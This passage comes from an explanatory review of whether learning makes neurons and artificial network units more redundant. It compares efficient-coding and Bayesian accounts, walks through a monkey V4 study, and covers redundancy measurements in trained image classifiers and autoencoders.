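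Later researchers applied the idea to noise. Liu and colleagues argue against this view. In their description of it, a later area has to decode the sensory neurons to make a decision, and information-limiting correlations make decoding less accurate. On this view, learning improves performance over weeks by rewiring the connections that carry signals forward, so that a new task's stimuli produce less redundant activity, and attention does something similar within moments by sharpening the neurons' tuning to relevant features and suppressing the variability they share.

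This substantially extends Barlow's hypothesis, which was about removing regularities in the stimulus. Barlow assumed there was no noise, so his 1961 paper doesn't address harmful noise correlations. A theory could easily be right about stimulus regularities and wrong about noise correlations.

In the ten-unit example from the previous section, removing noise correlations would make the units that share noise independent. The population would become twice as informative, but no single unit would become more informative. Liu and colleagues point out that the view implicitly assumes single units don't improve, since it treats the amount of information each neuron can carry as fixed, for instance by the energy it can use.

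### Perception as inference

The Bayesian account starts from the problem that an image never fully determines what caused it. A dark stripe could be a shadow or a crack. Hermann von Helmholtz suggested in the nineteenth century that the brain solves this by inference, and the modern version says that the brain has a model of how causes in the world produce sensory input, and that perception runs this model backwards. If x is a possible cause and E is the sensory evidence, Bayes' rule gives

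p(x | E) ∝ p(E | x) · p(x)

The *prior* p(x) is how probable the cause was before the evidence arrived, the *likelihood* p(E | x) is how well the cause would explain the evidence, and the *posterior* p(x | E) is how probable the cause is afterwards.

*Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference* (Lange and Haefner, 2022) assumes that sensory neurons themselves represent posteriors. A neuron that responds to vertical edges in one small patch of an image would then represent how probable such an edge is, given all the information the brain has, including information from the rest of the image. The brain could instead use sensory neurons only to measure the stimulus, and combine their output with priors only when it makes a decision.

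Suppose an animal is looking at three noisy patches, each equally likely to be vertical or horizontal. The first patch favours vertical by odds of 3 to 1, the second by 2 to 1, and the third favours neither. If the patches are unrelated, the probabilities of vertical are 75%, 67% and 50%. If the animal has learned that all three patches always have the same orientation, the combined odds are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 to 1, so the probability of vertical is 86% for every patch.

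After learning, all three neurons therefore represent the same evidence. The neuron for the third patch, which carried no evidence before, is now as informative as the others. The image still gives the animal the same odds of 6 to 1 as before learning, but you can now read all of that evidence from any one of the three neurons.

### Population codes and sampling codes

A neuron doesn't represent a probability directly, so the account also needs an assumption about how spikes encode one. Most proposals fall into two groups.

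In a *probabilistic population code*, the spike counts of many neurons jointly specify the posterior. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, give the arithmetic for neurons with independent, Poisson-distributed spike counts. If neuron n fires rₙ spikes, and on average fires hₙ(s) spikes for stimulus s, then

log p(s | r) = Σ rₙ log hₙ(s) + log p(s) + constant

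provided that the population's average total count is the same for every stimulus. If a neuron fires 4 spikes on average for vertical and 2 for horizontal, each of its spikes doubles the odds of vertical. To combine two independent pieces of evidence, the brain only has to add the spike counts of matching neurons, since adding logarithms multiplies the odds. More spikes generally mean a more certain posterior.

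In a *sampling code*, activity at any moment is one random draw from the posterior, and uncertainty appears as variability over time. If vertical has a probability of 86%, an on-off unit for vertical would be on in about 69 of 80 draws. Variability that looks like noise would then be part of how the brain represents uncertainty.

With either type of code, if two neurons' posteriors depend on the same evidence, their activity will too. The type matters more for how precisely we can predict the resulting correlations.

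### How feedback puts the same evidence into many neurons

In *The implications of perception as probabilistic inference for correlated neural variability*, Haefner, Berkes and Fiser (2014) built a sampling model of an animal that must decide which of two orientations a noisy image contains. The mechanism has five steps.

1. The animal learns from rewards that each trial contains one of two orientations, say vertical or horizontal, and never both.
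2. When an image appears, sensory neurons respond to the features they are tuned to and send this evidence forward.
3. A decision area combines the evidence into a running probability that the trial is vertical.
4. Feedback connections carry that probability back to the sensory neurons, where it acts as a prior. If the trial is probably vertical, vertical features become more probable and horizontal ones less so.
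5. Each sensory neuron combines this prior with its own input. Its activity now depends on evidence from other neurons and from earlier in the trial, as well as on what is currently in front of it.

The simulation had 1,024 sensory neurons and drew 80 samples per one-second trial. Even when the stimulus was only a grey screen, the running probability drifted towards one answer or the other by chance. Activity rose and fell together in neurons that favoured the same answer, and was less correlated between neurons that favoured opposite answers. A parameter, δ, controlled how strongly the task model linked the decision to sensory neurons. At δ = 0 the animal had learned nothing, so the task had no effect on the correlations and performance was at chance. As δ increased, both the task-related correlations and decision accuracy rose.

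The same mechanism should make the neurons share more information as each trial goes on. The decision area starts with no evidence, so its feedback is neutral, and the feedback becomes stronger as evidence accumulates. Haefner and colleagues also found that weak early evidence can reinforce itself and count for more than later evidence, because sensory neurons influence the decision area, which influences them in return. Exact inference would weight all the evidence equally, and the bias arises because the model updates its beliefs one sample at a time.

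Haefner and colleagues think the animal likely builds the task prior into its forward connections instead when the prior reflects permanent features of the environment, but can't do so for information that changes from trial to trial. In one experiment they discuss, a cue showed monkeys on each trial which directions of motion to distinguish. Evidence from the first half of a trial can't be in the forward connections either, because the animal didn't have it when the trial began.

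Lange and Haefner derived a more general result, which holds however neurons represent probabilities, so long as noise is negligible. They start from the premise that, once an animal has fully learned a task, its prior for each category equals the average of its posteriors from earlier trials in that category. On clockwise trials, for example, the animal has usually inferred features with a clockwise tilt, so it should expect those features when it suspects that the current trial is clockwise.

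It follows that a small increase in the belief that the trial is clockwise changes the neurons' activity in almost the same way as tilting the stimulus slightly clockwise. If π is the believed probability of one category, and π varies from trial to trial while the stimulus stays the same, this adds a covariance between neurons i and j of approximately

constant × var(π) × f′ᵢ f′ⱼ

where f′ is again how much a neuron's average response changes with the stimulus. This is the form of an information-limiting correlation. The Bayesian account therefore predicts that the correlations which efficient-coding theories expect learning to remove will grow as the animal gets better at the task.

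The derivation assumes that the animal has fully learned the task, the two categories are hard to tell apart, stimuli vary little within each category, and there is little other noise. When noise matters, the match is guaranteed only for codes in which average firing rates are linear in mixtures of probability distributions. Some sampling codes qualify, but probabilistic population codes of the kind described above don't. Lange and Haefner also simulated another effect, in which a learned prior filters noise even if the animal's beliefs don't vary. The task-relevant share of the variability rose in three of four simulated conditions and fell slightly in the other. So the prediction that redundancy rises is fairly robust for feedback of varying beliefs, but Bayesian inference doesn't always imply it.

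Neurons can become more informative while their information-limiting correlations grow, because feedback gives each neuron evidence it didn't have but gives the same evidence, errors included, to all the others. This corresponds to the step in the ten-unit example from independent units to units that share information, which left the total information unchanged. Real feedback won't match the example exactly. If beliefs vary for reasons unrelated to the current stimulus, such as a hunch carried over from the previous trial, that variation adds error and no evidence, unless later areas can correct for it.

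### What the two accounts predict

Liu and colleagues used the sampling model to predict what an experimenter should see during learning. In a simulated population of 256 neurons, total information fell, because computation can lose information but can't create it. In small subsets, the sum of the information each neuron carried individually rose, and this explained the growth in redundancy. An area that reads only some of the neurons benefits from this redundancy, especially if it reads few of them. This matters for experiments because electrodes also sample only a small subset.

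| After learning | Learning and attention reduce redundancy | Learning adds shared priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information in each unit | Roughly fixed | Rises |
| Total information, whole population | Rises | Stays the same or falls slightly |
| Total information, small recorded sample | Rises | Rises |
| Redundancy (I_shuffle − I_real) | Falls | Rises |
| Active task compared with passive viewing | Redundancy lower during the task if attention is responsible, similar if rewiring is | Redundancy higher during the task, if the brain uses the task prior only then |
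| Within a trial | No build-up expected | Redundancy rises as evidence accumulates |

The rows aren't equally useful for deciding between the accounts. Total information in a small sample should rise under both. More information per unit fits the Bayesian account better, but sharper tuning could also produce it. Passive viewing is also a weak test, because the brain might keep applying a well-learned prior when no decision is needed, and the Bayesian account would then predict little difference. The accounts disagree most clearly on the direction in which redundancy changes, especially if per-unit information changes with it.

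The comparison also has to stay within a single sensory area. Liu and colleagues note that both accounts predict more shared information between sensory and decision neurons after training, since an animal couldn't do the task otherwise.

### Where the accounts are compatible

Efficient coding and Bayesian inference don't conflict in general. Ganguli and Simoncelli asked how a population with a fixed number of neurons and spikes should arrange its tuning curves to carry the most information about a stimulus. They assumed that neighbouring tuning curves overlap by a fixed amount, so some neurons respond partly alike even in their efficient population. The best arrangement makes the density of neurons proportional to the prior probability of the stimulus. If orientations near vertical are twice as common as those near 45 degrees, twice as many neurons should prefer them, with tuning curves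 half as wide, and the smallest difference the animal can detect near vertical should be half as large.

This arrangement stores the prior in the tuning curves. A decoder can average the neurons' preferred stimuli, weighting each by how well it explains the current spikes. Common stimuli count for more because more neurons prefer them, so the decoder doesn't need a separate representation of the prior. In simulations with very few spikes, ten neurons brought this decoder's error within 1% of the ideal Bayesian estimator's. When ten neurons fired up to 10 spikes each, the error was 25% above the ideal, but the gap closed as Ganguli and Simoncelli added neurons. Their method works only for the arrangement that maximizes information, not for the alternatives they considered, such as minimizing discrimination errors.

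So the encoding can be efficient while the inference that uses it is Bayesian. A brain could store priors in both ways, using tuning curves for the lasting statistics of the natural world and feedback for the temporary demands of a task. Redundancy might then fall as a sensory system adapts to its environment during development, and rise when an adult animal learns to discriminate two gratings. The accounts disagree only about the second case, where the question is whether neurons within one sensory area share more or less information as the animal improves.

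## The experiment in monkey visual cortex

Liu and colleagues (*Science*, March 2026) tested whether learning raises or lowers redundancy by recording from one visual area in two macaques for weeks while the animals learned to tell orientations apart. Redundancy rose in all four learning periods, as the Bayesian account predicts.

### The task and the recordings

On each trial, a monkey watched 16 images of filtered noise, each for a tenth of a second, and then looked at one of two targets to report which of two orientations the images contained. The orientations were 0° and 90° in the cardinal task, and 45° and 135° in the oblique task. Difficulty depended on *coherence*, which runs from 0% (all orientations equally strong) to 100% (a clean grating). The two monkeys, R and G, each learned both tasks, so there were four learning periods.

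The researchers recorded from V4, an intermediate stage of visual cortex, using a grid of 96 electrodes implanted in each monkey. Some electrodes picked up a single neuron and others a small cluster whose spikes couldn't be separated. The researchers counted each neuron or cluster as one unit. A session yielded 34 units on average in monkey R and 83 in monkey G, but the number changed from day to day. More units carry more information, so a day with more units could have looked like progress in learning. To avoid this, the researchers fixed a number of units for each learning period, drew up to 1,000 random subsets of that size from every session, and averaged the results.

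The researchers made the images harder as the monkeys improved, so accuracy was not a useful measure of learning. Instead, they fitted a regression that predicts each choice from the orientations in the image. The *learning index* multiplies how closely the monkey's weighting of the orientations matches an ideal observer's by how strongly its choices depend on the images. A monkey that guesses scores near zero, and so does one that consistently relies on irrelevant orientations.

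According to the methods section of Liu and colleagues, each monkey had already learned one of its tasks before the surgery (cardinal for R, oblique for G). Monkey G had practised with the images on the left side of its visual field and struggled when they moved to the right, the side the implanted area responds to. Its oblique period therefore shows it relearning a familiar task in a new place, and only two of the four periods cover a discrimination that was new to the animal.

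### What changed with learning

The table gives the rank correlation across sessions between the learning index and each measure. A correlation of 1 means the two always rise together, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| | R, cardinal | R, oblique | G, oblique | G, cardinal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 23 | 14 | 48 | 38 |
| Units in each subset | 17 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
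| Redundancy (I_shuffle − I_real) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Redundant share of I_shuffle | 0.68 | 0.52 (n.s.) | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| I_shuffle | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| I_real | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.15 (n.s.) | 0.58 |
| Redundancy, passive viewing | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.74 | 0.06 (n.s.) | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Average noise correlation | −0.68 | n.s. | 0.52 | n.s. |

Redundancy started near zero in every period and was significantly higher in late sessions than in early ones. By the end, about half of the information in each unit was redundant, so the recorded units together carried only about half the sum of what each carried alone.

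I_shuffle rose in all four periods, while I_real rose more slowly in three and showed no significant trend in the fourth. Shared noise alone would have lowered I_real and left I_shuffle unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that learning redistributed information rather than destroying it.

The difference between I_shuffle and I_real can grow even if the units overlap no more than before. If learning doubled the information in every unit and changed nothing else, I_shuffle might go from 10 to 20 and I_real from 9 to 18, doubling the difference. The redundant share matters because it would stay at 10% in this example, whereas in the monkeys it went from about zero to about 50%.

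Nobody measured the information in all of V4, so redistribution remains an inference. In the simulated population of 256 neurons, where the total is known, subsets of 8 or 32 neurons gained information even though the whole population lost some. The increase in I_real among the recorded units therefore fits the Bayesian account even if V4 as a whole gained nothing. But the model can't show that redistribution occurred in V4, because its designers built the feedback in, and better forward connections would also raise I_real in a small sample.

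### Doing the task and just looking

At the end of most sessions, the monkeys saw the same kind of images without having to judge them. These passive trials are probably the best control in the study, because they come from the same electrodes on the same day. If learning had only rewired the connections that carry signals forward, redundancy should have risen in passive viewing too. It didn't rise there in three of the four periods, and in those three, redundancy late in learning was significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing.

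The difference seems to depend on the monkeys both having learned the task and performing it. Early in learning, they were already working for rewards, but in the three periods with early passive data, redundancy wasn't significantly higher during the task than during passive viewing.

Monkey R's oblique period is an exception. Redundancy rose with learning about as closely in passive viewing as it did during the task, and late in learning the two conditions didn't differ significantly. The University of Rochester's press article, *Learning makes brain cells work together, not apart*, leaves out this exception when it reports that the effect disappeared when the animals only looked. The exception is consistent with both the Bayesian account and permanent rewiring, and it's hard to draw a conclusion from 14 sessions with one animal.

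The comparison also isn't perfectly matched, because passive images lasted 0.4 seconds and task trials lasted 1.6 seconds. The researchers used windows of equal length for both, but if redundancy builds up during a trial, it had more time to do so in the task.

### Redundancy within a trial

Redundancy seems to build up within a trial. Liu and colleagues divided each trial into eight 200-millisecond windows. In late sessions, redundancy rose significantly across the windows in three of the four periods, as we would expect if the brain keeps feeding accumulated evidence back to the sensory neurons.

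Monkey R's cardinal period showed no such rise, and redundancy was already fairly high in the first window. The researchers suspected that the increase had happened too fast for them to see, so they repeated the analysis with 50-millisecond windows and found a rise over the first 450 milliseconds. A fast increase is plausible because this was the monkey's best task, in which it needed only about 3% coherence to be right 75% of the time. But they chose the finer windows after the first analysis had shown no rise, and redundancy still did not trend upward over the whole trial, so I count this period as weak support at most.

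The model predicts that information in the recorded units accumulates during a trial, but late in learning I_real grew less than predicted, and in some cases fell. Early in learning, both I_real and I_shuffle dropped markedly during the trial, presumably because neurons adapt to a stimulus that stays on. Liu and colleagues suggest that shared evidence from earlier in the trial partly made up for this loss.

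### How far to trust the result

Two monkeys is a small sample, and the four periods aren't independent replications. The significance tests also treat sessions as independent, although one day's recording resembles the next. Any two quantities that drift over several weeks will tend to correlate. In monkey G's oblique period, for instance, the variability of horizontal eye position correlated more strongly with the learning index than redundancy did (0.70 against 0.61). Controlling for that variability reduced the correlation between redundancy and learning to 0.37, which was still significant. In every period, the correlation stayed significant after controlling for any one of the ten eye measures, so eye movements probably don't explain it.

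Ageing electrodes are another worry because they pick up fewer clean single neurons and more clusters. When the analysis included only well-isolated neurons, the correlation between redundancy and learning stayed significant in all four periods, but in monkey G it dropped to 0.30 and 0.34. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller subsets (20 and 15 units instead of 44 and 55).

The "near zero" and "50%" figures also depend on the small size of the subsets. Suppose the units are interchangeable, as in the ten-unit example, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.001. Then the redundant share would be under 2% for 17 units, too small to distinguish from zero in data like these, but 50% for 1,000 units. Conversely, a share of 50% among 17 interchangeable units implies a share of about 98% among 1,000. So the study shows that redundancy among a few dozen units rose from undetectable to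 substantial, but V4 may already have had some redundancy before training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that studies which found information-limiting correlations without any task used at least ten times as many neurons.

Le and Wei (2026) point out that this kind of noise is hard to measure in general, because it may be small and other correlations obscure it. They add that studies of it have reached opposite conclusions.

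The measure is linear, so it could also mislead. If V4 already carried the relevant information in a nonlinear form, and learning made it linearly readable, I_real and I_shuffle would both rise without any neuron receiving evidence from another. The difference between the task and passive viewing is some evidence against such a change, at least a permanent one.

Monkey G's oblique period fits worst. This monkey never really learned to discriminate the two orientations. Its choices depended mostly on whether 135° was present, and it needed about 17% coherence to be right 75% of the time. Redundancy rose anyway, but I_real didn't. Declining recording quality may partly explain this. The period was particularly long, and I_real in passive viewing fell quite steeply as the learning index rose (−0.58). If the electrodes were losing signal, that loss could have hidden a real increase in I_real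 during the task.

The redundancy was also less specific than the model predicts. In the model, feedback goes mainly to the neurons most sensitive to the task. The recorded units that were most sensitive during the task did show more redundancy late in learning, but this is almost inevitable if a unit's sensitivity comes from shared evidence. When the researchers instead ranked the units by their sensitivity in passive viewing, the more and less sensitive halves differed little in redundancy. They reply that this pattern would appear if a monkey had learned a slightly wrong version of the task, and in their simulation an error of 20° was enough to remove the difference.

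### Feedback or local connections

If neurons do share evidence, V4 neurons with similar tuning could pass it directly to one another through local connections, rather than through a decision area. Liu and colleagues note that a model by Chadwick and colleagues increases redundancy through very similar mathematics without top-down feedback. In that model, a recurrent network learns to integrate evidence over time.

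They prefer feedback as the explanation because the effect depended on what the animal was doing. Local connections that stay fixed within a day should have much the same effect during passive viewing as during the task. But a signal from elsewhere could change how strongly local connections act during a task, so the result is evidence against fixed connections, not local ones in general. A more direct test would be to silence the feedback while a trained monkey does the task, which this study didn't do.

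The researchers also accept that redundancy might have other uses, such as making signals easier for other areas to read or speeding up later learning. The finding that redundancy rises with learning is therefore better supported than the Bayesian explanation of it. The press has covered the paper, but apparently no one has published a reply.

### Why earlier studies seemed to find the opposite

The average noise correlation over all pairs of neurons is a poor guide to redundancy. Before this study, researchers usually concluded that learning reduces harmful correlations. Liu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ni and colleagues, which found that this average fell in visual cortex as monkeys learned a task.

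Take four units, two that prefer vertical and two that prefer horizontal, each carrying linear Fisher information of 1. Suppose that before learning, the noise correlation is 0.2 between units with the same preference and 0.1 between units with opposite preferences. I_real is then exactly 4, the same as I_shuffle, so there is no redundancy. Now suppose that learning makes the animal's belief fluctuate between "vertical" and "horizontal". That pushes the two pairs in opposite directions, and the correlation between opposite units drops to −0.1. The average correlation falls from 0.13 to 0, which looks like an improvement, but I_real falls to 2.9, so redundancy has gone from 0 to 1.1. (I kept the information in each unit fixed to isolate the effect of the correlations. In the monkeys it rose.)

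The same combination appeared in real data during monkey R's cardinal period. Average noise correlations fell clearly as the monkey learned, as in the study by Ni and colleagues, while redundancy rose. A researcher who looked only at the average correlation would have reported that learning decorrelated the neurons.

The comparison with *Perceptual learning of fine contrast discrimination changes neuronal tuning and population coding* (Sanayei, Chen and colleagues, 2018) is more complicated. Sanayei and colleagues recorded from V4 while two monkeys learned to judge whether an image had more or less than 30% contrast. Responses came to change more steeply with contrast around 30%, where the monkeys needed the precision, and most of the gain in population information came from gains at single electrodes. That agrees well with the rise in I_shuffle. Noise correlations fell, and Sanayei and colleagues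 concluded that the changes in correlation also improved population coding. But Liu and colleagues read the paper's comparison of real and shuffled data as showing the same growth in redundancy. Sanayei and colleagues had attributed the larger effect of shuffling after learning to a floor effect, because there was so little information before learning that shuffling could hardly change it. A floor effect would explain an increase in absolute redundancy, but not the increase in the redundant share that Liu and colleagues found in their own monkeys.

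*Changes in tuning curves, not neural population covariance, improve category separability* (Feather, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came closer to measuring the same thing, in a monkey learning new visual categories. In V4 and inferior temporal cortex, responses to the two categories became easier to separate because single neurons changed their tuning. Interactions between neurons made the responses harder to separate than if the neurons had responded independently. In the terms used here, I_shuffle rose and I_real was below it. Feather and colleagues attribute the improvement to changes in the forward responses, whereas Liu and colleagues would look for feedback.

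A third explanation for why units become more informative is that their responses vary less from trial to trial. *A neural geometry approach comprehensively explains apparently conflicting models* (Cheng, Sanayei and colleagues, 2025) analysed several kinds of data, including V4 recordings from monkeys learning a contrast task, and concluded that this drop in variability is the main cause, rather than changes in tuning or correlations. The drop and redistribution could be the same event. In the ten-unit example, mixing the units' activations left their average responses as sensitive as before and halved their noise, so a researcher who looked at one unit at a time would have seen only a drop in variability.

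Most of the V4 studies found that single units come to carry more information with learning, but they give different explanations. *The Effect of Learning on the Function of Monkey Extrastriate Visual Cortex* (Rainer, Lee and Logothetis, 2004) measured how much information 83 V4 neurons carried about which of four pictures a monkey was seeing. When noise partly hid the pictures, neurons carried 0.40 bits about familiar ones and 0.34 about new ones. In the most informative quarter of the neurons, the figures were 0.67 and 0.47. When the pictures were clear, familiarity made no significant difference. This is what you'd expect if learning supplies a prior, since priors matter most when the evidence is poor. But Rainer and colleagues analysed each neuron separately, so they couldn't tell whether the extra information was shared between neurons.

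A difference in measures doesn't explain at least one conflicting result. *Conditioning sharpens the spatial representation of rewarded stimuli*, a study of primary visual cortex in mice, found that learning lowered noise correlations specifically between cells with similar tuning, most of all where the trained stimuli met. Such correlations usually make a population redundant, so learning probably reduced redundancy here, at least locally. The species, area and task all differ from those in the monkey study, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that learning makes sensory neurons more redundant everywhere.

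### Single neurons that match the whole animal

The monkey results may also help explain why, in several experiments, one well-chosen neuron carried about as much information about a stimulus as the animal's choices revealed. This has long been puzzling because the animal may be able to use thousands of such neurons. If their noise were independent, 10,000 equally good neurons together should detect a signal 100 times weaker than one neuron can.

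The recordings of Liu and colleagues show a milder version of this. In monkey R's oblique task, a linear decoder that read only the recorded units needed 5.2% coherence to be right 75% of the time, and the monkey needed 5.8%. In the cardinal tasks, the monkeys did only a little better than the decoder. Monkey R's threshold was 3.3% and the decoder's was 4.5%, so the monkey behaved as if it had only about twice the information in the few dozen recorded units, even though it had all of its visual cortex available.

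Liu and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the shared noise that Zohary and colleagues proposed. It adds that, after learning, a neuron appears to perform as well as the whole animal partly because its activity already includes evidence from many other neurons, most of them unrecorded.

*Rapid learning in visual cortical networks* starts from the opposite premise, that behaviour is much more accurate than single neurons would predict, in which case there is no puzzle. Whether single neurons match the animal probably depends on the task and on how researchers choose their neurons, since a search for the best neuron in an area will find a better one than a random sample would. Where single neurons do match the animal, they need not be special. If they share information about the stimulus with their neighbours, an experimenter could decode it very well from either.

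## Whether redundancy grows as artificial networks train

Training makes the units of some small image networks more redundant, although the result depends on the network's width and the training method. For language models, there seems to be no published measurement of how redundancy between single units changes during training, and some of the indirect evidence suggests that it decreases.

### What carries over from the monkey experiment

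You can't directly apply the measure that Liu and colleagues used in monkeys to an artificial network. A neuron's response to the same image varies from trial to trial, but a standard trained network produces the same activations every time. The noise variance σ² in f′²/σ² is therefore zero, so any unit whose activation changes with the stimulus has infinite linear Fisher information, and comparing I_shuffle with I_real is meaningless.

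Mutual information has a similar problem. An activation is a number with many decimal places, so one unit can in principle have a different value for each of 60,000 training images. That value alone would then be enough to identify the image, and therefore its label. Every unit would carry all the information about the label, even before training, and the degree of redundancy would always equal the number of units. Gutknecht and colleagues explain that standard networks have infinite information capacity, at least in theory, which rules out the usual analysis.

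Researchers therefore need a substitute for trial-to-trial noise. One option is to treat different inputs with the same label as repeated trials, so that two handwritten 7s count as two presentations of a 7. The "noise" then includes real information, such as the digit's slant. Other options are to add random noise to the activations or to use dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero. Gutknecht and colleagues instead *quantised* the activations, rounding each one to one of eight levels during both training and analysis. The rounding is random. With levels evenly spaced from −1 to 1, an activation of 0.2 lies a fifth of the way from 0.14 to 0.43, so it becomes 0.43 a fifth of the time and 0.14 otherwise.

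These substitutes aren't equivalent. Rounding errors are independent across units, so they can't create information-limiting correlations, but an unusually slanted 7 shifts many units at once, much as shared noise does in a brain.

Any redundancy in a feedforward network must also have a different cause. In the Bayesian account, a decision area sends its current belief back to sensory neurons while the stimulus is still there. A feedforward network computes its layers once, in order, so later layers can't influence earlier ones for that input. Training does send error signals backwards, but these change the weights, not the activations. The forward connections can still learn priors. In the earlier example of three patches that always share an orientation, a layer that receives input from all three could learn to combine the evidence and give every unit the same odds of 6 to 1. But that redundancy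 would be permanent, whereas in most of the monkeys' learning periods it appeared only while the animal was doing the task.

### Why training might make units redundant

Most networks have more units than their task requires. If a layer has 500 units and the task needs only 50 different features, the spare units can respond to irrelevant details, do almost nothing, or repeat features that the layer already has.

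*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) looked for such spare units in image classifiers from a quarter to four times the standard width. It called units redundant if weighted sums of other units could almost reproduce their activations, and prunable if removing them barely changed the network's answers. Doubling the width usually more than doubled the number of redundant units, prunable units or both. The number of redundant units grew most slowly in two kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where it increased only about in proportion to the network's width.

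Networks that memorized random labels also developed spare units, so redundancy needn't reflect anything useful that a network has learned. Some redundancy also exists before training. Casper and colleagues show that the expected number of spare units in a randomly initialized network is proportional to its width. Their experiments compare networks of different sizes rather than the same network at different points in training, so they show that extra width affects redundancy but not when the redundancy develops.

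Weight decay could turn spare units into copies of other units. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which has roughly the same effect as adding the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimizes. Suppose a later unit needs a feature with a total weight of 1. Putting all of that weight on one unit adds 1² = 1 to the sum, while putting a quarter of it on each of four copies adds only 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4.

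However, each copy also needs incoming weights, and the penalty on those can cancel the reduction. For units that pass on positive inputs unchanged, four copies with incoming and outgoing weights of 1/2 have the same combined effect as one unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the squared weights add up to 2 in both cases. So copies don't always reduce the weight decay penalty. The more important effect of weight decay may be to erase whatever the training data doesn't keep reinforcing, including the random starting values that made the units different.

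Dropout encourages redundancy more directly. Suppose only one unit in a layer of five carries the answer, and dropout silences one unit at random for each training example. The network then has to guess on about a fifth of the examples. A second unit carrying the same information would prevent this.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers of ten units. Some learned to copy one of two inputs and others learned XOR. Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers for both tasks. Networks that learned to copy with dropout could lose over half their units without much effect. Those that learned XOR with dropout stayed fragile when Proca and colleagues removed the most synergistic units first, presumably because XOR requires combining information from both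 inputs.

Redundancy could also grow because activations for inputs of the same class become more alike. Late in the training of a classifier, the activations of its last hidden layer often gather around one point per class, which is called *neural collapse*. This would strengthen the ceiling effect. In the earlier example, ten independent units distinguishing two stimuli had a degree of redundancy close to 5. If the variation within each class shrinks to a quarter of its original size, every unit carries almost the full bit, and the degree of redundancy rises to nearly 10 without any unit becoming a copy of another.

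### What works against redundancy

When a network has few units, storing the same information in several of them leaves less room for other information. Gutknecht and colleagues studied this by training autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstruct it, on photographs of faces. The bottlenecks had 12, 16, 20 or 128 units. Among the three smallest, narrower bottlenecks ended up less redundant and more vulnerable, with median vulnerability varying about a hundredfold. Early in training, vulnerability in the smaller bottlenecks rose briefly to about 1, meaning that a typical piece of information depended on one particular unit, and then fell to much lower values.

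In the network with 128 bottleneck units, redundancy rose quickly during the first pass through the training data in every layer except the first, then barely changed. Vulnerability was practically zero throughout training, so learning can't have made it low. It was probably low because the network had spare capacity. Telling 100,000 training images apart takes only 16.6 bits, while 128 units with eight levels each could hold up to 384 bits.

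A designer can also penalize redundancy directly. Barlow Twins, a 2021 method for training image networks without labels, takes its name from Horace Barlow and turns his original hypothesis into an objective. The network processes two distorted versions of each image, for instance with different crops and colours. For every pair of output units, the method computes Cᵢⱼ, the correlation across images between unit i's output for one version and unit j's output for the other. Training then minimizes

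Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is small if each unit responds in the same way to both versions, so that it ignores the distortions. The second is small if different units are uncorrelated. Two identical output units would have a correlation near 1 and incur a large penalty.

The penalty doesn't remove all redundancy from the network. Two uncorrelated units can still share information. For example, if one unit's output is distributed symmetrically around zero and a second unit outputs the square of that value, their correlation is zero even though the first determines the second. The penalty also applies only to the final outputs during training, which come from extra layers that users normally discard afterwards, so the layers they keep may still contain duplicates.

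Other objectives reward redundancy. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections between its units and can restore a pattern from a damaged version. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained each unit to maximize the redundancy between two sources of information about its output: the correct value and the input from all the other units. Networks of 100 units could store about 1.59 patterns per unit, compared with 0.14 for the classic learning rule. This redundancy is between one unit's two inputs, not between units, but it means that the rest of the network contains each unit's correct value and can repair it.

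### Digit classifiers during training

The most direct evidence that redundancy grows comes from another experiment by Gutknecht and colleagues, in a November 2026 revision of their paper. They trained ten small networks, each with different random starting weights, to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set with 60,000 training images. Each network had five hidden layers. They analysed three of these layers, which had only five units each, so that differences in width couldn't distort the comparison. After 10,000 epochs, or passes through the data, the networks reached 95.5% accuracy on new images.

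The degree of redundancy rose sharply in the first epoch in all three layers. It then levelled off in the earliest layer, while in the two deeper layers it dipped and rose again later in training. In all ten networks, both deeper layers ended up more redundant than the earliest one. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer of every network. The main trends were the same with six or ten rounding levels instead of eight.

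So as these networks learned, more single units carried information about the digit, and less of that information depended on any one unit. But redundancy can rise even if units overlap only by chance, as Samengo's formula implies, so this doesn't show that the units started duplicating one another. Vulnerability can fall for the same reason. If each of five units carries a random share of the information about the label, and that share grows from 20% to 60%, the degree of vulnerability falls from 0.61 to 0.08. Gutknecht and colleagues leave null models, which would measure such chance effects, to future work.

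The distinction hardly matters for probing or ablating a single unit, because several units carry the label either way. It does matter for the comparison with monkeys, because Liu and colleagues measured redundancy that comes from correlated variability, and their measure would be zero for units that overlap only by chance. As in the monkeys, learning made single units in the digit classifiers more informative, but it isn't clear that these units became redundant in the same sense.

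Gutknecht and colleagues then set each of the five units in each layer to zero, one at a time. The average drop in test accuracy ranged from 2.8% to 16.9% across the three layers. The networks were still quite fragile, even though their vulnerability had fallen throughout training.

A unit's contribution to vulnerability (the share of the layer's information that is lost when the unit is removed) predicted the damage fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.72 across all three layers, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the individual layers, from earliest to deepest. More common measures of a unit's importance, such as weight size or activity, mostly failed on the same units.

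Gutknecht and colleagues prove that the information lost when a unit is removed sets a minimum for the damage, whatever the later layers do with the information that remains. Because the readout is frozen, the lost information sets no maximum and so can't predict the damage perfectly.

### Dropout in the digit classifiers

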